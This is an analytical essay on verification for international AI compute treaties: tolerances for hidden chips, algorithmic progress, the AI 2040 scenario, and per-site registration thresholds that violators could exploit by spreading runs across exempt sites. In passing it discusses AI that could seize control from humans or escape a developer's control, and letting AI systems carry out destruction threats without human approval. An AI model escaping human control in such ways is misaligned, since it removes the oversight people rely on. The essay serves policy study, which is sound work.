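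MIRI allowed for part of this when it set the limit. Its staff cited the threefold estimate and noted that more recent data seemed to show a much faster trend. If algorithms improved 20-fold a year and the agreement took two years to take effect, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could by then do what a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP does today, which is nearly the size of the largest run at the time of the draft.

The formula becomes less reliable as the number of chips gets small. Methods that work best in large runs save less as runs shrink, so g should decline over time unless researchers find methods that suit small runs. The model also has to fit in the chips' memory. The entry of 16 chips after three years of 20-fold gains is therefore too low to take literally, but a fall from 130,000 chips to a few thousand does not require extending the formula that far.

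### Faster chips

Faster chips, unlike better algorithms, wouldn't require a change to the tolerance, because it is measured in H100-equivalents. If a new chip is twice as fast, a violator needs half as many, but each one counts double. Inspectors searching a warehouse would still have to know which chips they were looking for, since a tolerance of 10,000 H100-equivalents might correspond to fewer than 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200s.

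Better chips also make a violation cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a yearly increase of about 1.3-fold in the computing a dollar buys. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed threefold each year, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall almost fourfold a year. That cost affects which states or groups can afford to cheat, but the number of H100-equivalents they need depends only on the algorithms.

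A violator who hid chips before the agreement began benefits from new hardware only if it can obtain some, and new chips are the easiest for inspectors to track. Better methods get more out of every chip it already has. Some software also helps chips finish the same operations sooner, and Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention as an example. In the calculation of chip numbers, such techniques raise utilization, which can't exceed 100 percent.

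### Gains for developers with more compute

Everyone can use a better algorithm, including developers with far more chips. If efficiency triples, 1,000 hidden chips can do what 3,000 could do before, but a declared developer with 100,000 chips can do what 300,000 could, so its proportional lead is unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues argue that larger developers have gained more than smaller ones, because the most important improvements work best at large scale.

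Whether this makes hidden chips less worrying depends on the kind of danger. A model that finds security flaws may do less harm if defenders have a much better one. That sort of danger depends on the violator's position relative to everyone else, which shared progress may not strengthen. Other dangers have a fixed threshold. If a certain level of skill is enough to help a novice make a pathogen or to automate AI research, the violator needs to reach only that level, whatever other people have, and every gain in efficiency reduces the number of chips it needs.

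Developers with more compute would normally reach a given danger level first, which would give others some warning, and perhaps time to prepare defenses, before small groups reached it. An agreement that caps everyone's training runs removes most of that lead. Declared developers would stay below the cap while a violator with 10,000 hidden chips might exceed it, so the first model to reach that danger level could be one that nobody else knew about.

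### Whether progress would continue under an agreement

The estimates all come from years when developers were building ever larger models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the training budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and this growth may explain much of the efficiency gain that others have attributed to the passage of time. If the best improvements help only in larger runs, an agreement that stopped runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency. It would also make new methods harder to discover, since a method that looks useless in a small experiment might be valuable in a large one that the agreement prohibits.

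*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme version of this argument, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even if AI researchers suddenly made much better algorithms, capability would rise little until someone had accumulated more chips.

The evidence for such strong dependence on scale is limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to runs about a million times larger than the smallest ones in their fit. Their result is sensitive to how well they tuned the LSTM, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. A violator's run of 10²⁴ FLOP would also be almost 80 times as large as the 2023 runs to which they extrapolated, so it could already exploit the improvements that depend on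 scale.

Davidson accepts that progress would slow if compute stopped growing but expects the effect to be small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. If it had kept its runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might have given a gain of 2.5-fold. The slowdown is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart, and its training runs haven't grown much in that time. But his argument is about companies that keep the compute they have. Under a strict agreement, legal training runs might be hundreds of times smaller than before, a much larger change than the one he considers.

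*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) helps reconcile the two positions. Training compute for the best models rose nearly 5,000-fold, which explains most of their improvement. Among the smallest models that reach a given score, shared technical progress and companies' private methods matter much more. An agreement that froze compute might therefore keep the frontier from advancing quickly, while the compute needed for existing capabilities, which is what matters for hidden chips, kept falling.

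A violator could also use published papers, datasets and training code, which would remain in circulation and take time to exploit fully. Patel and Han found that better data accounted for most of the gain in small runs, and good public datasets are easy to copy. They could also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which many people would still be allowed to run under Scher and colleagues' draft. The small model would then benefit from the far larger amount of compute used to train the stronger one. Aguirre's accounting rules count that compute toward the total, but inspectors can't apply them to a run they don't know about.

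AI systems that do research are the greatest uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much they have sped up work at Anthropic, though the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. He puts the share below 50 percent after accounting for the extra computing power Anthropic gave its researchers. He concludes that rules on research compute would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

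Tadepalli models the speed of software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If an agreement cut research compute to a thousandth of its previous level, progress would slow about 22-fold. To make up for that, a project would need about 285 times as much labor. It couldn't recruit that many people, but it might be able to use copies of a capable model, which would also need chips. The formula is based on experience at companies with plenty of compute, and nobody knows whether it holds for a project with so little.

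Algorithmic progress would probably slow under an agreement that reduced compute, but it is unlikely to stop soon. A violator could still apply what others had published in the first few years, when the tolerance would also be least tested. Even a twofold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the number of chips needed from 130,000 to below 10,000 in under four years.

### Research restrictions and leaks

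The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft are meant to hold g near 1, so that N(t) stays near N₀ and the parties don't have to keep lowering the tolerance. MIRI's staff add that if research had stalled, scaling laws might finally support firm predictions about what a run of a given size could do.

If the restrictions worked almost perfectly and efficiency rose by only 10 percent a year, it would take 27 years for the number to fall from 130,000 chips to 10,000, which is longer than most AI chips last. At 50 percent a year, it would take a little over six years. Even an imperfect ban would therefore be valuable, since slowing progress from threefold a year to 50 percent a year would keep the original number usable for four more years.

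Leaks can also be sudden. AI companies have unpublished methods, and a state might steal them or already have them on its territory. If a single leak made training ten times as efficient, the number of chips needed would fall at once from 130,000 to 13,000, with no change to the chips in the inspectors' records. Even if progress then continued at only 10 percent a year, the number would fall below 10,000 in less than three years instead of 27.

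Such leaks are also hard to notice, because a research result can fit in an email. Checking monitored training runs against MIRI's list of approved methods would keep new methods out of declared projects, but it wouldn't reveal which methods a secret project was using. The tolerance therefore depends on the violator's own g, which may be well above the rate for everyone else.

The ban would also make the estimates in the table harder to update. Ho and colleagues could measure progress because developers kept publishing new models, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for recalibrating the compute limit depends on the same kind of evidence. That evidence disappears if nobody may openly train more efficient models. The official estimate of g could stay at 1 for years while the violator's efficiency rose, and inspectors would have no public benchmark they could use to detect the increase.

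Negotiators would be taking a risk if they set the tolerance as though the restrictions were certain to work. If they instead assumed a twofold yearly gain, the tolerance after two years would be 33,000 chips rather than 130,000. They could raise it again at a scheduled revision if informants and tests on approved small runs gave good evidence that progress had stopped. A tolerance that was too high would be harder to correct, because the chips they had agreed to overlook could finish the run before inspectors learned that the methods had improved.

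## A fixed quantity or a share of the world's chips

A tolerance of 130 chips, or of 130,000, is a fixed quantity. Negotiators derive it from a training run they want to prevent, and it doesn't depend on how many chips everyone else has. They could instead state the tolerance as a share of the world's stock, such as 1 percent. A share makes sense if the danger is a race, because a hidden project then matters only if it could catch up with the monitored developers before someone finds it.

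Negotiators who set a fixed quantity first assume how long hidden chips might run, then calculate how many they can tolerate. If they set a share instead, they estimate how many chips will stay hidden despite their efforts and calculate how many years the agreement can safely last.

### The hidden share in *AI 2040*

The most detailed version of the share approach is in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors recommend a policy they call Plan A and describe year by year what might follow. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. Developers in many countries continue their work under inspection, publish nearly all their research, and make their models more capable mainly by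 adding chips. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top experts in every field, and start moving toward superintelligence again in 2040.

The team recommends this but doesn't expect it to happen. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that five of the co-authors put the chance of Plan A at 3 to 15 percent. In his account of the scenario, companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute. This threshold is about 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of some 280 million. Inspectors can't trace about 1 percent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners retired old chips. Half of the missing 1 percent later turns up in data centers that analysts identify from satellite images, and both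 governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

Estimates of the hidden share differ. The best-known is in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, where Scott Alexander, who wrote some passages of the plan, says the team expects inspectors to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 percent. The team's own supplement on covert AI projects covers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. If both governments act competently, the team expects China to obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's compute (an 80 percent interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

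| Share of world compute | What it describes | H100-equivalents, out of 280 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Existing chips that inspectors fail to track down, according to Astral Codex Ten | 4.2 million |
| About 1% | The most that either side could still be hiding after the first year | 2.8 million |
| 0.5% | Sales still untraced after the satellite search | 1.4 million |
| 0.1% to 1.4% | What a Chinese diversion effort could obtain | 280,000 to 3.9 million |

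Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above the pessimistic end of the team's interval, and 0.1 percent is the optimistic end, so they are convenient bounds. But both are forecasts about an inspectorate that doesn't exist. Epoch AI, working from public sources, has matched only 15 percent of the world's compute to identified facilities, and its estimate of chips smuggled into China comes to about 3 percent of the stock. Inspectors with sales records and a right of entry would do much better. A hidden share of around 1 percent seems plausible, but reaching 0.1 percent would require almost everything to go right.

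### How fast a hidden project would advance

The team's main assumption is that a hidden project would be slow because it would have little compute. One member wrote, in a reply to readers in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal, even if the state had prepared the diversion well.

To get from compute to speed, the team estimates how much a shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The best guess, according to Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes it six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Larsen gives only the figure for a tenfold cut. If other cuts follow the same pattern, then

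S = (F / H)^0.78

where S is how many times slower the hidden project is, F is the research compute of a leading company before the deal, and H is the hidden project's compute. The exponent is 0.78 because 10^0.78 is about 6. For a thirtyfold gap, S is about 14, and the ends of Larsen's interval give 6 and 22.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimates that in an open race it would take about a year to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could seize control from humans. At one fourteenth of that speed, a hidden project that started in 2030 would finish in 2044. One reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan worked out nearly the same dates from the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project: about 2043 for AI that matches top experts and 2044 for superintelligence. The shortage of chips therefore seems to explain nearly all of the delay in the team's model. Alexander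 summarizes the time a hidden project would need as "somewhere north of a decade".

The same reader couldn't see why a project would take more than ten years to do what others were about to do in one, especially when Plan A would publish everyone's algorithms. A team member replied that the covert project in that branch has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world had about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them doing AI research. The team accepts the drawback that a covert project can use the published algorithms. This is one of the main reasons the plan relies on adding chips, since a covert project can't copy a data center as it can an algorithm.

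The team sees about a 10 percent chance that a covert project reaches the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then. The 10 percent estimate must depend partly on inspectors or spies finding the project first, because the shortage of chips alone can't explain it. At the fast end of Larsen's interval, a thirtyfold gap slows the project by a factor of only six, so it would finish in 2036. The team expects lie detectors and better monitoring to make everyone confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Even without those tools, it thinks someone would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though it is less sure of that.

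Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty about speed comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. He also says the comparison could be undermined by two open questions, which are whether developers can prevent the theft of model weights and how much a project could gain by training its own model on the outputs of a better one. A violator that stole a frontier model would start with nearly the best capabilities available, and its small stock of chips would matter mainly for further progress. The team expects monitoring of legal AI services to make it very hard for a secret project to use expert-level models for its research.

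A reader also asked whether a hidden project might get ahead with a radically different AI design, such as one modeled on the brain. The reply was that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success, so sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute seem rare. That is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about a project that can run thousands of capable AI researchers.

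### The same hidden chips under both methods

The table applies both methods to three hidden stocks. It is based on a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, close to the total at the end of 2025, and a leading company that uses 1 million of them for research, somewhat more than OpenAI had. The running times are calculated at half of peak speed, and the last column uses the formula for S.

| Hidden share | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Times slower than the leading company |
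|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 330,000 | 51 minutes | 35 days | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 13 hours | 1.5 years | 19 |
| 0.0006% | 130 | 90 days | 250 years | About 1,000 |

Both of the shares from *AI 2040* would be too large under a strict ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at 0.1 percent, the hidden chips could complete nearly 700 prohibited runs a year. To prevent a violator from finishing one run in 90 days, inspectors would have to account for 99.9994 percent of the world's stock, and nobody has proposed a way to do that. If the ban applied only above 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have to account for about 99.4 percent, which is within the range hoped for in *AI 2040*.

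A strict ban can still be useful, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP includes a large safety margin and a few secret runs of that size might do no harm. But counting chips wouldn't enforce the ban if 22,000 of them were hidden. Enforcement would depend on informants, restrictions on research, and the violator's fear of discovery.

A managed slowdown can tolerate many more unaccounted-for chips, because the monitored developers keep making progress and a hidden project gains little by reaching a level of capability years after everyone else. If the formula still holds at such a small scale, a project with 130 chips would progress about a thousand times more slowly than the leading company had, and would be unable to compete.

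The 1.5 percent row is more worrying. A hidden project with 330,000 chips would have a third of the leading company's research compute, and would need only 2.4 years to make the progress the leader would have made in one. *AI 2040* puts this at a decade or more because it assumes a thirtyfold gap with the leading companies, while the gap here is threefold. A share of the world's stock is therefore a poor measure on its own. Negotiators also need to know how much of the remaining 98.5 percent any one developer was using for research, because a given hidden share is closer to the leader's research compute when the world's chips are spread among more companies.

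The same formula can also be used to calculate how much hidden compute the parties can tolerate. If the leading company was a year away from dangerous AI and the parties want ten safe years, the hidden project has to be at least ten times slower than the leader, which means it can have no more than about a nineteenth of the leader's research compute. In this example that is 52,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.24 percent of the world's stock. Larsen's interval gives a range of 15,000 to 78,000. For twenty safe years, the best guess falls to 21,000, or just under 0.1 percent.

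A managed slowdown also becomes more like a strict ban whenever the frontier stops. In *AI 2040*, the monitored developers hold their AI at the level of top experts from 2035 to 2040, while any hidden project keeps working. Kokotajlo is unsure whether even a decade would be enough to make superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with him, note that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if the problem is still unsolved. But if a hidden project would catch up in about 2043, a pause that lasted until 2050 would leave it in the lead for years. The parties would have to find more of the hidden chips before they could safely wait that long.

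### A constant share of a growing stock

One objection to a percentage is that it permits more hidden chips as the world builds more. Hamamoto reports that the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034 in the scenario. A tolerance of 0.1 percent would then allow 60 million hidden H100-equivalents, about three times the world's total at the end of 2025. They could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under five hours.

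This wouldn't matter in a pure race, because if everyone has more chips, a project with 0.1 percent of them is as far behind as before. But 60 million chips would be far too many to overlook if the danger begins at a fixed amount of compute, as with AI that can help make a pathogen.

The team answers that a hidden stock wouldn't grow with the world's. China would divert the chips before the deal or in its first months, and after that inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a licensed data center. As a share of the world's total, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fall from about 0.5 percent in 2029 to 0.0025 percent in 2034. The hidden chips would also wear out. One reader believed that most such chips break after about five years of use, and a covert project would have trouble replacing them.

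This is a good answer to the worry about hidden projects, but it also shows that the tolerance shouldn't stay a percentage. If inspectors can follow every new chip, there is no reason to permit 60 million missing ones in 2034. Negotiators could use a share of the world's chips at the start to decide how many hidden chips the agreement can withstand, then set that number as the limit and keep it there as the stock grows. Inspectors would then treat losing track of 0.1 percent of new production as a serious failure.

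If the world destroys chips, a fixed hidden quantity becomes a larger share of what remains. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty for a strict ban explains that destroying existing chips would lengthen the time a group needs to build superintelligence, as long as algorithms don't improve. But it would also make any chips that escaped destruction more important. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 22 million, less than half a percent. If the other parties then destroy 99 percent of the declared chips, about 219,000 declared H100-equivalents remain, and the hidden project has almost a third of the remaining total.

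A member of the *AI 2040* team used the same number in discussing the plan. He argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would not gain much geopolitical advantage under Plan A but might under a shutdown. He imagined a world in 2040 that had learned to live without advanced chips and was still negotiating how to restart AI, while the covert project had made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. He didn't think the outcome was obvious. Under a shutdown, the hidden share rises on its own and nobody is ahead of the violator, so only a fixed quantity makes sense.

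### If the deal fails

Tom Davidson's criticism is about the chips that inspectors do monitor. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The deal would hold back research while the world's compute grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal failed, developers could turn all those chips to research at once.

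Davidson uses the team's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundred times as much compute would then make it about 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033. By 2040, with ten thousand times as much compute, it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day. Developers would also have a store of published algorithms that the deal had forbidden them to use.

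A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that compute isn't the only input. If researchers need a week to see the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten that wait. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI systems would have to find ways around nearly every such delay immediately. The objection makes the 600 figure hard to believe, but an explosion only 25 times faster would still be too quick for most governments to react to.

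In 2034, one thousandth of the monitored stock would be 60 million H100-equivalents, or 40 times the team's median estimate for a hidden project. A developer that could secretly misuse that small a share of its declared chips would be a greater threat than a covert data center. Under a managed slowdown, a strict tolerance for missing chips therefore does little good unless inspectors can also be nearly certain how the declared chips are being used.

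Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew about this problem and designed part of the plan so that a failed deal would return the world roughly to where it was before. In the scenario, the US builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's without killing many people. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each side could also hold switches that disable the other's chips. The team calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction.

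Davidson doubts that governments would carry out this threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. But if the US broke the AI deal, China would have to destroy American data centers knowing that it would lose its own in return. It could keep them by joining the race instead. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. He suggests that governments might have to let highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval, which would have obvious dangers.

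If the destruction did go ahead, hidden chips would become more important, though perhaps less than one might expect. Davidson notes that countries would keep some compute in protected storage, equal to what they had before the deal. China would store 8 percent of the world's pre-deal total. A hidden stock of 1.5 percent would add almost a fifth to that, and one of 0.1 percent would add just over 1 percent. Either hidden stock would be small next to the 80 percent the US would have in storage.

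Davidson leans toward an alternative in which the world stops building chips and lets capability grow slowly through better software. Larsen thinks a version that limits compute is promising to study and would be easier to enforce than his team's own proposal. This alternative would leave much less unused compute for a race if the deal failed. But Davidson admits that software, unlike hardware, leaks to covert projects. If the world's stock were frozen at 22 million chips, a covert project with 22,000 would keep its 0.1 percent share for as long as its chips lasted, and every leaked improvement would make them more productive. Negotiators would therefore need a lower tolerance for unaccounted-for chips and would have to keep lowering it. Davidson proposes limiting the leaks by improving security and favoring algorithms that work only at large scale.

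### Whether states would cheat

All of these calculations assume that some state wants to hide chips. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought this was probably wrong. The participant argued that if the world were willing to adopt Plan A, or to dismantle its chip factories, the American and Chinese governments would be genuinely afraid of AI and neither would want a secret project, while nobody else could easily hide 100,000 chips. The participant also put the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, and expected that other states would then bomb it. Even a successful project, on this view, would have to build factories and robots before it could use its advantage, and these would be easy to see in a world without advanced computing.

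Another participant replied that fear doesn't remove the incentive to exceed the limit. Each of the two powers can gain an advantage over the other by developing AI somewhat more powerful than would be best for both. If they become more afraid, they will agree on a lower limit, but each will still gain by going a little above it. The first participant answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The other accepted this but said it was a different argument, because it concerned whether states respect the limit, which depends on honor and transparency, while fear determines where they set it.

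The reply is right that agreeing to a limit and obeying it when nobody can see are separate decisions. A government might sign because it wants its rival to stop. It will refrain from cheating in secret only if it believes that its own project would be too dangerous even if the rival had one too. Another reader made a similar point about very efficient algorithms, and called this a significantly higher bar than signing.

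The odds of discovery discussed here wouldn't deter every state. If a state has a 70 percent chance of being caught and a 30 percent chance of success, cheating is still worthwhile on average if it values success at more than about 2.3 times what it would lose by being caught. In a border dispute, those odds would be a strong deterrent. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance over its rivals might value success at a hundred times the loss, unless it also believed that the project would probably escape its control.

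Fear of superintelligence is most likely to deter a state from secretly building superintelligence itself, since the violator would face the danger first. It deters smaller violations much less. A state could be terrified of superintelligence and still see little risk in secretly training a model slightly better than the limit allows, for code-breaking or weapons design. It might also fear that its rival was doing the same. These smaller violations need the fewest chips, and inspectors enforcing a strict ban with a low limit would have to catch them.

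## Limits per site and limits on the total

Inspectors can enforce a low limit on training only if they know which buildings to visit. Several proposals therefore set a per-site threshold, an amount of computing capacity above which an owner has to declare a site and accept monitoring. Owners of smaller sites don't have to report anything.

The registration threshold applies to each site separately, and nobody adds up the sites below it, so a country can have ten exempt sites or ten thousand and still comply. Chips at exempt sites are unaccounted for, just as smuggled chips are. Scher and colleagues write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", but their draft agreement doesn't cap that number.

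Exempt chips also make hidden ones harder to notice. Suppose inspectors know from production records how many chips a country should have, and subtract the registered ones. The remainder is

U = E + H + error

where E is the number of exempt chips, H is the number of deliberately hidden ones, and the error comes from imperfect records. If the remainder is 9,000 H100-equivalents, the government can say that small laboratories own them all. Inspectors can't easily contradict it, because small laboratories don't report.

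### MIRI's covered chip cluster

The most detailed per-site rule comes from MIRI, which calls any group of chips that must be in a monitored facility a "covered chip cluster." *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It, part of an earlier version of the draft, defines this as a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owners have networked them to work on tasks together. MIRI later added a limit on memory.

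The capacity limit is measured in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16, or 15,840. At 8 bits it is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the score stays the same. Two standard servers with eight H100s each, or exactly 16 in total, remain exempt. A third server in the same building makes all three a covered cluster. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack is also a covered cluster.

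MIRI chose a limit of 16 AI chips partly from calculations about training and partly to avoid affecting ordinary people. If Anyone Builds It notes that very few individuals own that many and that nobody would exceed the limit by keeping a few old game consoles. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, since smaller clusters are harder to find. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave eight chips as clearly safe, and MIRI thinks 16 is probably still safe for some time.

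The same-place condition applies even to chips with no cables between them. This is sensible because an owner could connect the chips quickly after an inspector left, and because an inspector can check the chips' location more easily than their use.

The bandwidth condition covers fast links between buildings. According to Scher and colleagues, 25 gigabits per second is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so hobbyists wouldn't meet this condition just by being online. MIRI also wanted the limit low enough to make it difficult to train one model across several exempt groups. But the wording needs work, because the limit applies to the total bandwidth between all the machines, so thirty homes with one-gigabit connections might exceed it together. MIRI's comparison with ordinary internet connections suggests MIRI didn't intend this.

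The last condition covers chips that work together over slow links. Exempt sites become a covered cluster as soon as their owners network them for a shared task, however little data the sites exchange. This closes the loophole in the agreement's text, but an inspector who visits one of the sites would see only two servers, which would be lawful on their own.

Governments would have 120 days to bring every covered cluster into declared facilities and send inspectors a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days. A large data center could stay where it was, under private ownership, but the owner of a few dozen chips might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely.

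The only rules for exempt owners are that they may not combine their chips into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. Governments may not break up a large cluster to bring the pieces under the limit.

### Speed thresholds in other proposals

Two other proposals set their oversight thresholds in FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for Miotti and colleagues and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for Aguirre. These equal about 100 and 1,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed, or half as many at its 8-bit speed.

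The table treats each threshold as a limit on one site and compares it with the same proposal's ban on training, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP for Scher and colleagues and 10²⁷ FLOP for the other two. It assumes that chips run at half their 8-bit speed and lose no efficiency when spread across sites.

| Proposal | Oversight begins above | Approximate H100s | Time for one exempt site to reach the ban | Exempt sites needed to reach it in 90 days |
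|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years | 9 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 320 years | 1,300 |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 32 years | 130 |

Scher and colleagues set the lowest site threshold, about 6 times lower than Miotti and colleagues' and 60 times lower than Aguirre's. But their limit on training is a thousand times lower than either of the others, so a violator needs the fewest exempt sites to break their ban. Nine sites with two servers each would be enough, so under an agreement this strict, the total compute at exempt sites matters even when there are only a few of them.

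Aguirre's threshold, set out in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, applies to chips in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. To keep running, these chips would need regular permission from a remote "governor", initially the seller or another authority, which would also receive data on their use. The rule would not cover slowly connected chips, however many there were.

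Both proposals also ban speeds a hundred times higher, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Aguirre's ban limits how fast an AI system may compute its outputs. A company could own a data center with a million H100s and comply by running many separate systems in it, so the ban doesn't limit the size of a site or a country's total.

The United States briefly had a per-site rule. The 2023 executive order on AI required reporting for single data centers with 100-gigabit networking and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the order's separate threshold for models, 10²⁶ FLOP, applied only if the model was trained in a data center of that size. A developer who split the same training run across several smaller data centers might therefore have had nothing to report.

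Thresholds in FLOP/s also tighten as chips improve, because fewer chips are needed to reach them. Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 8* puts Aguirre's threshold at about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, worth some $5 million. That makes one B200 equal to ten H100s, although by 8-bit speed a Blackwell chip like the B200 equals only two to three. The higher ratio probably comes from measuring speed in even shorter number formats, so a treaty would have to specify the format. Aguirre concedes that the rule would cover smaller and smaller clusters over time, and perhaps eventually single processors.

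### A thousand lawful sites

Suppose a thousand laboratories, hospitals and small companies in one country each own 16 H100s. None has to register under MIRI's rule. Together they own 16,000 chips, which cost about $500 million. Finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes 13,000 H100s, so these 16,000 could finish one in 73 days if they worked as well at separate sites as they would at one. At that rate, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under 18 hours.

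A thousand institutions could each keep two servers for their own research without doing anything wrong, and their government could still requisition all 2,000 within days. Secretly linking the sites would violate the rule against networking exempt chips, but inspectors would have no list of the sites and no obvious place to look for the links.

Sixteen thousand chips are also only about 0.08 percent of the world's stock, which was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 3.36 million of those belonged to owners outside China that Epoch AI hadn't identified individually, a mix of smaller companies and unknowns. If one in 200 of that group were at exempt sites, those sites would already hold about as many chips as in the example, though spread over many countries.

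MIRI's staff don't expect there to be many "loose" H100-equivalents once inspectors have cataloged the covered clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to report anyone who assembles new clusters from them. They give no estimate of the number. Their own limit on training implies that 130 would be enough for a prohibited run, so the number would have to be very small to rule one out.

The draft is unclear about whether exempt sites can receive new chips. One article tells inspectors to follow every new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared cluster. This conflicts with another article, which tells governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales so that they notice new clusters, and so suggests that small buyers could still install chips elsewhere. Under the stricter reading, if inspectors succeed, the total compute at exempt sites is a temporary problem because it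 can only shrink as old chips wear out, but a small laboratory could never replace its own servers.

Koopmanschap and Barten come close to proposing a limit on total compute. They write that all combinations of chips above a compute threshold need monitoring, and that undetected chips can violate an agreement if their combined compute exceeds it. But they consider the search for hidden capacity successful when no facility above the threshold remains unknown. The search could therefore count as successful even if a thousand smaller sites together exceeded the threshold.

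### Ways to limit the sum

The simplest change is to lower the site threshold. A violator who needs A chips must use A / s sites if each exempt site may hold s chips. The table applies this to 90-day runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which take 130 and 13,000 chips. The last column uses Baker and colleagues' conversion to show what a private owner could keep.

| H100-equivalents allowed per site | Sites needed for 130 chips | Sites needed for 13,000 chips | Gaming processors with the same capacity |
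|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 813 | 48 |
| 8 | 17 | 1,625 | 24 |
| 1 | 130 | 13,000 | 3 |

Halving the threshold only doubles the number of sites a violator has to organize. More people would know about the project, which raises the risk of a leak, but a government that can recruit nine laboratories can probably recruit seventeen. Lowering the threshold also quickly increases the burden on ordinary users. At one H100-equivalent, someone with four powerful gaming computers would have to register, and inspectors would need access to private homes. A limit of 8 H100-equivalents, which MIRI has considered, would still exempt one standard server. A much lower limit would greatly reduce privacy and still not cap the total compute a violator could spread across sites.

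Regulators could instead count all the chips that one owner controls, wherever they are. A company with nine exempt sites would then have 144 chips and would have to register them all. Most small businesses and hobbyists wouldn't be affected, but a university would, since two dozen departments with one server each would count as a single large holding. Companies would also have to reveal who ultimately owns them, because a violator could otherwise put each site under a different name. The rule works well against private firms but is much weaker against a state, which can give chips to a ministry, a hospital and a nominally independent company and then direct all three.

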